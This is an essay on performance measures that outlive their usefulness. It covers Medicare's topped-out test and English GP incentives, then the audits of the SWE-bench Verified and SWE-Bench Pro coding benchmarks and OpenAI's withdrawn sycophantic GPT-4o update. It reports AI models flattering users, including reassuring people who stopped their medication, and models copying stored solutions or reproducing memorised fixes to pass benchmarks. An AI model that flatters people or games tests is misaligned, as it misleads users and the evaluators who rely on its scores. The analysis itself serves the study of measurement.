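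The National Quality Forum's *Acute Myocardial Infarction (AMI): Persistence of Beta-Blocker Treatment After a Heart Attack* describes a harder measure that was also available. It counts patients who stay on the drug for six months after leaving hospital. A prescription at discharge does little good if the patient stops taking the drug in the second month, and plans that all score 98% on prescribing may differ a good deal in how many patients keep taking it.

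### Medicare's test for "topped out" measures

Medicare has a formal rule for deciding when a measure has reached this point. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, calls a measure "topped out" when hospitals' performance is so high and unvarying that it no longer allows meaningful distinctions. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, sets out two criteria for hospital inpatient care, and a measure has to meet both:

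1. The 75th and 90th percentiles are statistically indistinguishable, meaning that the difference between them is within twice the standard error of the full data set.
2. The truncated coefficient of variation is 0.10 or less.

Three-quarters of hospitals score at or below the 75th percentile. The standard error, which shows how precisely the data establish the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hospitals. To find the truncated coefficient of variation, analysts remove the top and bottom 5% of scores and divide the standard deviation of the rest by their mean (CMS, *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP*, 2017).

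In a hypothetical group of 20 hospitals, one scores 70% on a measure, one 94%, one 95%, two 96%, three 97%, five 98%, four 99% and three 100%. Counting up from the lowest score, the 15th hospital's score is the 75th percentile and the 18th's is the 90th. The table shows the test's results for these scores, for the same scores with the worst hospital at 93% instead of 70%, and for a measure on which hospitals' scores are spread evenly from 52% to 90%.

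| Invented scores | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Twice the standard error | Truncated coefficient of variation | Topped out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst hospital at 70, the rest from 94 to 100 | 99 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Worst hospital at 93, the rest unchanged | 99 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.02 | No |
| Even spread from 52 to 90 | 80 | 86 | 5.3 | 0.15 | No |

The evenly spread measure fails both criteria, as it should. The other two results are reversed. A single very low score increases the standard error, so the gap between the 75th and 90th percentiles becomes small by comparison. The second criterion cannot detect the problem because analysts remove extreme scores before calculating it. A regulator who applied the test mechanically to these 20 hospitals would retire the measure that had identified a hospital failing three patients in ten.

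Among thousands of hospitals, one bad hospital makes little difference, but the standard error becomes so small that the first criterion is very hard to meet. CMS's 2017 analysis of 14 measures for dialysis clinics included one on whether patients received an adequate dose of dialysis. Its 75th percentile was 96.0% and its 90th was 97.7%. The standard error across 6,101 clinics was 0.084, so the gap of 1.7 points was about ten times the permitted size, and the measure was not topped out. The same spread of scores from 50 clinics would have met both criteria.

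The standard error of the full data set is an odd measure to use when comparing two clinics. It describes how well the data establish the national average, but the comparison depends on how much each clinic's score varies by chance. In a clinic with 60 patients, the difference between 96.0% and 97.7% is a single patient.

CMS also seems to have miscalculated the second criterion for some measures. For the clinics' infection ratio, it gives a mean of 0.964 and a standard deviation of 0.57, which makes the coefficient about 0.59. Its table lists the coefficient as less than 0.01 and marks the criterion as met, possibly because someone divided by 100 an extra time. The error did not change any decision, since all 14 measures failed the first criterion.

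A measure that meets the test is not automatically removed. The inpatient rule lists seven other reasons for removal, including that a measure no longer matches clinical guidelines, that better scores do not lead to better results for patients, and that its costs outweigh its benefits. CMS weighs these case by case. In outpatient care, no single reason is enough, according to eCFR's *Requirements under the Hospital Outpatient Quality Reporting (OQR) Program*. A measure stays until CMS removes it through formal rulemaking with public comment, unless it raises concerns about patient safety. The eCFR regulations for Medicare's hospital bonus scheme have the same default.

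This default protects measures from hasty removal and helps keep old ones in use. The topped-out test only detects scores bunched near the top, so it would never have flagged the Dutch clear-up rate, which was falling.

Medicare still replaces measures. In July 2026 it decided to remove three inpatient measures of whether hospitals give drugs or other treatment against blood clots, but gave no reason in the announcement (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). It also adopted a measure of harm from blood clots after surgery, which is closer to what patients care about. Both changes take effect with payments for the 2030 fiscal year.

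### What a measurer loses by retiring a measure

Retiring an indicator ends its data series. NCQA's figures showed a rise from two-thirds to 98% over ten years, but after 2007 they could not show whether plans had kept it up. Replacing an indicator can mislead readers. A plan that scored 98% on prescriptions might score 70% on patients still taking the drug six months later, and a reader who missed the change of definition would think care had collapsed. The usual solution is to run both measures together for a year or two so that readers can see how the old scale relates to the new one, but hospitals then have to collect both sets of data.

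Van Thiel and Leeuw report that Meyer and Gupta recommend using several indicators that are uncorrelated with one another and "varying but comparable". Varying and comparable conflict, because every change in an indicator makes comparison with earlier years harder. Two good measures of the same thing should agree, so the call for uncorrelated indicators makes more sense if performance has several parts. A new measure adds information only if it sometimes moves separately from the existing ones, in which case it may cover a part that nobody was watching.

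The more serious worry is that performance will drop. In 2014 the payers in English general practice stopped paying for a group of indicators, but practices' electronic records continued to show much of the relevant work. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, used records from 2010 to 2017 for 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients. They compared 12 indicators that had lost their payment with six that had kept it. All 12 fell in the first year, while the six changed little. The abstract gives three of the falls:

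| Indicator that lost its payment | Fall in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | 62.3 | 59.0 to 65.6 |
| Thyroid test for patients with an underactive thyroid | 12.1 | 10.6 to 13.6 |
| Cholesterol under control in patients with coronary heart disease | 10.7 | 7.8 to 13.6 |

The 62-point fall in recorded lifestyle advice is probably the least important. Doctors have to enter this advice by hand, so many may have kept giving it but stopped recording it. Some may also have ticked the box in earlier years after a very brief conversation, which would have made the old figure too high. The drop in thyroid tests is better evidence that patients received less care, because laboratory results update the record automatically. The cholesterol figure is less clear, because an untested patient cannot count as having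 their cholesterol under control.

The six indicators that kept their payment make it unlikely that general pressure on practices explains the whole difference. Such pressure could explain part of the difference, since practices short of time would presumably protect the work that still earned money. The study did not measure whether patients' health suffered.

Bruce Guthrie, who led the study, had been less concerned about withdrawal a few years earlier. Guthrie and Morales (2014), in *What happens when pay for performance stops?*, found no evidence of serious harm so far but asked for future changes to be evaluated, a request that the later results justified. Scotland provided another test when it abolished the whole payment framework in 2016 to reduce paperwork for GPs. It kept collecting some of the data for three years, so researchers could compare 16 indicators with England's. Medical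 Xpress (2023) reports that the researchers linked the end of the payments to a decline in quality.

An indicator can still be useful after it stops distinguishing good performers from bad ones. It may remind doctors to do something, or be the basis for paying them to do it, and performance may stay at 98% partly because somebody is still counting. A measurer who looks only at the spread of scores will miss this. It is a mistake to keep a topped-out measure for ranking, but not necessarily to keep it as a safeguard, even though the published figures are identical.

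The British results do not show that NCQA was wrong to retire its measure. The British payers withdrew money from the practices that provided the care, while NCQA stopped publishing a comparison of insurance plans. American doctors also had strong trial evidence for prescribing beta blockers, even without a measure. But NCQA could not tell from its own figures whether prescribing stayed high, because it had stopped collecting them.

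In Nursing in Practice, Minchin advises payers who plan to remove incentives to at least monitor the quality of care afterwards. Cancer Care Ontario does this in an annual report on its retired indicators, and reserve status at the National Quality Forum is a similar compromise between keeping a measure and dropping it. Monitoring takes little extra work when the data come from records that staff keep anyway, such as laboratory results, but a lot when someone has to read through charts.

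### Why head teachers did not mention ossification

In Carol Fitz-Gibbon's 1997 survey, 104 head teachers answered open-ended questions and raised all of Smith's consequences except ossification. The survey is the main direct evidence on how often people whose work is measured notice ossification. Fitz-Gibbon stressed that the heads were reporting problems they had already perceived, not theoretical ones.

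None of the 104 head teachers raised ossification unprompted. If even 3% of head teachers had been ready to do so, the chance of this happening would be only about 4%, so very few of them thought of it as a problem worth writing down. Ossification may still have been present.

To detect Smith's paralysis, Fitz-Gibbon would have needed the heads to report something that did not happen, such as a new way of teaching reading that nobody tried because it might lower the test results. People more easily remember a colleague who cheated than an experiment they never considered. National tests in English primary schools were also only a few years old at the time, and an organisation probably takes longer than that to become rigid.

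Head teachers were the wrong people to ask whether the tests had become outdated. They could see that a table was unfair to their school, and they commented on misinterpretation, but judging whether the tests still separated good teaching from bad across the country required the national figures. The tests had also hardly had time to go out of date.

Goddard and colleagues also left out ossification when they reported their NHS interviews under five of Smith's headings. They left out misinterpretation and measure fixation too, so the omission is weak evidence that ossification in particular was rare.

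Both of the outdated measures described above were identified from data rather than complaints. Wiebrens and Essers compared the clear-up rate with arrests and prosecutions, and NCQA's committee looked at ten years of scores. Van Thiel and Leeuw recommend similar checks, including comparing reports over several years and between organisations, and consulting outside sources such as an ombudsman or client panels. They add that a small set of indicators covering only part of the work is more likely to mislead if it never changes.

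## AI coding benchmarks that stayed in use after they stopped measuring ability

AI companies test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, usually marked automatically. From August 2024 the standard benchmark for programming was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects ("SWE" is short for software engineering). In February 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and had helped build the benchmark, reported that at least 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. It recommended a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July, when it estimated that about 30% of the replacement's problems were broken too.

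The measurers here are the companies and research groups that choose a benchmark, run it and interpret the scores. They are measuring AI models and the developers that train them. An AI company that publishes its own model's score is therefore both measurer and measured, as the English health authorities were when they monitored hospitals and were accountable for the same figures.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a model

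Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, taking its problems from 12 public Python projects on GitHub. Each problem begins with an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a change. A programmer had already dealt with the issue by submitting new code and tests that check whether the code behaves as it should.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It edits the code, and the benchmark software then runs two groups of tests:

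1. Tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. These check that the model has solved the problem.
2. Tests that passed both before and after the fix. These check that the model has not broken anything else.

A model solves a problem only if its code passes every test in both groups, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

Many of the original problems were unfair. In one, a program ignored an option that users could set, and the test required a warning whose exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which any of the three found a serious flaw and chose 500 of the rest for a new set. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with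 16% of the old one.

The new benchmark was attractive because it used real bugs instead of puzzles, marked answers automatically, and had been checked by people. OpenAI also used it in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The Decoder, a technology news site, called it the long-time gold standard for AI coding, on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed for small leads. According to Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, companies use scores of this kind to decide which tools to buy.

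Small leads on SWE-bench Verified meant less than they seemed to, partly because scores depended on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. Brand and Denain (2025) reported in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a custom scaffold raised one Anthropic model's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. Developers also left out problems that would not run on their computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research institute. A score of 75% on those 477 would fall below 72% if the other 23 counted as failures.

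### The audit of February 2026

In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slowdown. It selected 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any fault they found.

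As OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue. A model that solved the problem under any other name failed.
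- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description did not mention. One programmer had fixed three issues at once, but the benchmark's description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed on the other two.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. Developers train their models on public text and code, including the 12 projects, so the training data may include the programmer's fix. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models over as many as 15 turns to draw out details they should not have had. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when prompted with only the problem's identification number.

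The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI did not estimate how many each model had seen or how many points the exposure added. Its best evidence that exposure raised scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem's description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

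### How far a correct solver could get

The figure of 59.4% is the share of broken problems among the 138 that OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 may also have faults, but their tests cannot have been impossible to pass, because o3 solved them consistently.

If the 82 faulty problems always reject a correct answer, a model that solved every problem without having seen any of the answers would pass the other 418 and score 83.6%. A higher score would need another explanation.

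The assumption is probably too strict. OpenAI described the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model might guess a function's name from how the rest of the code is written. So 84% is a rough guide to where scores stop being informative, and an honest model could score somewhat higher.

When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, still below this level. An Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, so it must have passed about 50 of the 82 faulty problems even if it solved all the others. It may have seen the fixes in training, inferred what the tests required, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

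The same 82 problems also did more damage as models improved. The table assumes again that nobody can pass them.

| Score | Problems failed | Share of those failures due to the 82 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 334 | 25% |
| 74.9% (best score six months before the audit) | 126 | 65% |
| 80.9% (best score at the audit) | 96 | 86% |

In 2024 a model usually failed a problem because it could not do the work, but by 2026 the cause could easily be a fault in the problem, although nobody had changed the benchmark. The slow rise in scores from 74.9% to 80.9% might therefore have reflected a shortage of solvable problems rather than AI reaching its limits in programming.

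The early scores still have some value. Faulty tests cannot explain a rise from 33% to 75%, and they affect every model, so they would not have changed the ranking much while scores were low. Exposure is a bigger problem for rankings because it depends on each developer's training data.

### Broken tests and training exposure

Broken tests lower a model's score and exposure to the problems raises it, so a score of 80% could be close to the model's real ability by accident. OpenAI also found evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass its underspecified tests. Suppose two models each solve 404 problems, but the first solves none of the 82 faulty ones and the second solves 31 of them from memory. The first has then solved 97% of the sound problems and the second 89%.

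Errors from broken tests are the measurer's fault, and they pass the fixed-behaviour test. Even if no developer had trained a model with the benchmark in mind, a test that required a function name the task didn't state would still have rejected correct solutions, and readers would have underestimated the model.

Training exposure comes from how the developer trained the measured system. A developer that deliberately trains on the benchmark's answers is gaming it, and that exposure would disappear if developers did not change their behaviour in response to the benchmark. Some exposure would remain, because a developer that collects public code for ordinary reasons will also pick up the answers. The measurer is partly to blame for this remaining exposure because it built the benchmark from public material. OpenAI warned at the launch in 2024 that models trained on internet text were likely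 to have seen the problems.

### Why the faults lasted so long

The 2024 screening was more thorough than this result suggests. If every discarded problem was faulty, the developers removed about 1,160 faulty problems and missed roughly 90, a catch rate of about 93%. Those 90 still made up a sixth of the remaining problems because so many of the original problems were faulty. The real catch rate was probably lower, since OpenAI admitted that the screening was likely to throw out some good problems.

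Outside checks of SWE-bench Verified were too optimistic. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of its 500 problems were faulty. They found 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. OpenAI's engineers found a much higher rate among the hard problems they examined, perhaps because they had 64 attempts at each to study. The two groups also chose their problems differently, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

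Brand and Denain rated the risk of training exposure as high. They noted that nearly half of the problems came from a single project, Django, and that half of them dated from 2020 or earlier. Anyone choosing a benchmark in mid-2025 therefore had a published warning about one of the two faults, but developers kept reporting the score.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In November 2026, its page on the benchmark still gave the old estimate of 5% to 10%, although OpenAI's count is at least 16%.

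One reason for the delay is the cost of having experienced engineers review 138 problems six times each, which comes to at least 828 reviews before any second checks. Another reason is that the first developer to drop a common benchmark makes its model harder for customers to compare with rivals' models. Nobody could retire the benchmark for everyone, so OpenAI could only stop reporting its own scores and ask other developers to do the same. Medicare officials, by contrast, have a written rule that lets them retire measures that no longer distinguish between hospitals.

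OpenAI's audit started from problems that a model failed, so it was good at finding tests that were too strict but poor at finding tests that were too lenient. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the 12 projects to review code that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would not have accepted many of the changes. The study covered only 95 of the 500 problems, and a maintainer may turn down working code for reasons of style, but it suggests that code can pass the tests without being acceptable software.

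### The replacement and its withdrawal

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to report results on SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, had introduced this benchmark the previous September. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes its problems as harder and more varied, with code that models had not yet seen. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, also moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark. The public set has 731 problems in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

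OpenAI had run its exposure check on the new benchmark and found fewer and milder cases. The February article reports no similar check of the tests, even though most of the article is about bad tests. This was a serious omission because the new benchmark also drew its problems from the history of real software projects. Programmers on such projects write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests often reject other correct solutions.

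Scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and had begun rising before OpenAI recommended the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the results of OpenAI's later audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems as suspicious. In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, investigated each flagged problem and a researcher made the final decision. In another, five software engineers reviewed each flagged problem.

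| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | OpenAI and the original SWE-bench researchers | Scale AI |
| Auditor | OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Problems judged faulty | 82 (16.4% of the set) | 200 (27.4%) by agents and a researcher; 249 (34.1%) by engineers |
| Best score before the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |

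OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It named no replacement, but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing models.

This audit did look for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, and the agents in 4.1%. The other faults were over-strict tests, descriptions that left out something the tests required, and descriptions that misled the model.

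The ceiling calculation gives a stranger result here than for SWE-bench Verified. Excluding the lenient tests, about 23% of the problems were faulty by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. If all of these rejected correct answers, a model working without help could score at most 75% to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, which is 26 to 36 problems above that ceiling. Either some of the faulty problems could still be passed, or models were getting help.

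Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark from its rankings before OpenAI's audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company had found some models copying solutions from the projects' stored history of changes. The models do the copying, but whoever runs the test can prevent it. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks access to the internet.

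OpenAI audited a benchmark it had helped to make and then one made by another company, and its own models competed on both. In February, The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic motive, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals that do well on it. The published evidence fits that suspicion poorly, because OpenAI reported exposure in its own GPT-5.2 and had to admit in July that its advice had been wrong. Still, people should not have to rely on a competitor to find out that a widely used benchmark is broken.

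Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail showing the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the problems. Using OpenAI's list of the 82 faulty problems, a developer could report its score on the other 418 without running the model again. The second score would not correct for models having seen the problems in training, and the cleaner subset would need checking from time to time.

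### A measure with a published ceiling

METR's own measure of AI ability, the time horizon, also reached its upper limit, but METR told readers when it did. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means that a model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a human expert two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

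To find the horizon, METR runs a model six times on each of its tasks and fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the horizon and k the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, p is one half.

The method needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose that a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and there are few longer ones to try. Its horizon then depends on the steepness, k, which has to come from the model's results on other tasks. The horizon is about 20 hours if k is 1.5, 32 hours if k is 1, and 58 hours if k is 0.7.

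In an account of its sources of error, METR (2026) said that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

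METR has other practices that the coding benchmarks lacked. About 85% of its tasks are private, so models are less likely to see the answers in training. Software and people both look for runs that a model passed by cheating, and several reviewers decide how to score them. METR also logs changes on its page, including a March 2026 correction to its own calculations.

The notice could have come earlier. In February 2026, METR published a figure for Claude Opus 4.6 with a confidence interval that ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI noted. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" at the time. But readers had to hover over a point on the chart to see the interval, which they can't do when the chart is copied into a post.

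Some critics think the ceiling is the lesser problem. In January 2026, Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks were unrealistic and that the human times came from a small and biased sample. In November, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on the chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can manage, citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. METR had made some of these points itself. In a list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

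METR published updated measurements on 20 November 2026, about six months after the notice. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers marked the designs and found none of them useful. Expert marking avoids rejecting good work over a function's name, but it is slow and expensive, and it depends on the markers' judgement.

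## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The quantitative results had been favourable, but some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. This behaviour is called sycophancy, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies to models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval.

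The release finished on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining right away. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that it reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

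OpenAI published a short account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gave much more detail on training and testing. The software developer Simon Willison had called the first "relatively thin". On the day the second appeared, he compared it to a good report on a system outage (Willison, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

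### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI updates a model by training it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

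The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply three points above a flattering one. User ratings add two points to the flattering reply, and some other change adds two more. The honest reply still wins by a point with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply wins by a point and training starts to favour it. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, but in this case only testing the combined model would reveal the problem.

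A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound probably can't judge the answer, but can tell whether it was pleasant to read.

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford later measured this preference in a study published in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that the study included experiments with 2,405 people. Those who had talked to a flattering AI model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. Users' honest ratings can therefore reward a model for giving bad advice.

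### What OpenAI saw before the launch

OpenAI puts each candidate model through several kinds of checks before releasing it. One is an A/B test, in which it gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | The candidates chosen for user trials were among the highest scorers |
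| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage | Users liked it |
| Hands-on "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the launch process did not include one | None |

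The A/B tests did not independently confirm that the training had worked, because they counted thumbs-up ratings and the training had pushed the model towards answers that earned them. If flattery raised the score in training, it would also raise it in the test. Usage figures didn't solve this problem, since people also return to a model that flatters them.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

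The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found the version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

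Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy in the channel but did not use the word in its formal test results. The employees spoke anonymously and may have wanted to distance themselves from the decision, while OpenAI had reason to present the warning as vague. OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so at least some people at the company knew what to look for.

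### Were the testers' impressions too noisy to act on?

A company cannot stop a release every time an employee finds it odd, because people disagree about how a conversation feels. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants graded the same chatbot replies for behaviours such as sycophancy and harmful advice. Their scores for individual replies had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

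Testers may also have different tastes from users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. The testers were right in April, but that does not show they usually are, because OpenAI did not report how often they had doubted earlier updates that turned out fine.

Noise is a good reason to ask more testers. If the graders' errors are independent, the average score of five graders like those in the Kirgis study would correlate at about 0.78 with the average of another five. The study's main findings stayed the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used, so two people can disagree about single replies and still agree on which model is worse.

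The A/B tests had a different weakness. They could be precise because they included many people, but they were biased towards flattery. A larger trial would have reduced the noise but not the bias, making OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and testers complain about 70% of those and 20% of the rest. After a complaint, the chance that the update is sycophantic is 28%. The update then passes its A/B test. If OpenAI assumes that 80% of sound updates pass the test but only 20% of sycophantic ones do, it will lower its estimate to 9%. If sycophantic updates actually pass as often as sound ones, the estimate should stay at 28%, because passing is not evidence either way.

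A 28% chance would justify delaying an update to investigate, but not abandoning it. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it beforehand, so waiting a week would probably have done little harm. A complaint as vague as "slightly off" is hard to investigate because it doesn't identify what to test, but staff had been discussing sycophancy, which the Model Spec already discouraged.

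OpenAI could have drawn on existing tests for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces such testing back to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then found ways to test whether assistants matched users' views or copied their mistakes. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI said it was researching related issues such as emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its launch process.

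### Training on approval and judging by approval

The training failure is a standard case of Goodhart's law. OpenAI used ratings as a proxy for good answers, and training pushed the model towards whatever raised the ratings. The case fails the fixed-behaviour test because training on the ratings moved the model towards flattery.

The failure in the review passes the test. If a version had become flattering for some other reason, users in the A/B test would still have liked it, the offline evaluations would still have included no questions about sycophancy, and OpenAI's managers would have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

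Something similar had probably happened a month earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored after the withdrawal, released in late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The restored version did not have the April update's new reward signal, but ratings may have influenced it in other ways, since OpenAI said it uses them to help teach its models. Restoring an even earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

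The A/B tests were also part of the optimisation. OpenAI's engineers made many candidates, narrowed them down to a handful and tested these on users. They released the version, known internally as HH, that users preferred and were more likely to return to daily. Choosing the best-liked candidate favours flattery even if none of the candidates was trained on ratings. If five candidates vary in flattery by chance and users always prefer the most flattering one, the chosen candidate will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations more flattering than the typical one. If the next update starts from that candidate, flattery can build up.

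OpenAI may have mistaken approval for usefulness, a case of surrogation like the one BP's bonus scheme may have encouraged. But it also had a commercial reason to value approval. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracked this rate because it showed that people found ChatGPT useful enough to come back to. Either the mistake or the commercial motive would have led to the same launch. The quick withdrawal suggests that nobody wanted this much flattery, although it also protected the company's reputation after its most vocal users complained.

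### Fixing only one of the failures

If OpenAI had left the thumbs ratings out of training but kept its launch process, the April update would probably have been less extreme. GPT-4o would still have been at least as sycophantic as the March version, and the A/B tests would have kept favouring flattering candidates. Any later change that made the model more flattering would have passed the same checks.

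If OpenAI had added a sycophancy evaluation and taken the testers seriously, it would probably have stopped the release. But the evaluation's result would have depended on the standard OpenAI applied. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asks what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A test that compared the new version only with the March version might have detected the increase, but it would have treated the March version as acceptable.

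Training would also have kept producing flattering candidates. Engineers could have adjusted them until one passed, which would have turned the evaluation into another target. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that training against visible flattery may eventually teach models to flatter without people noticing. He still considers subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term.

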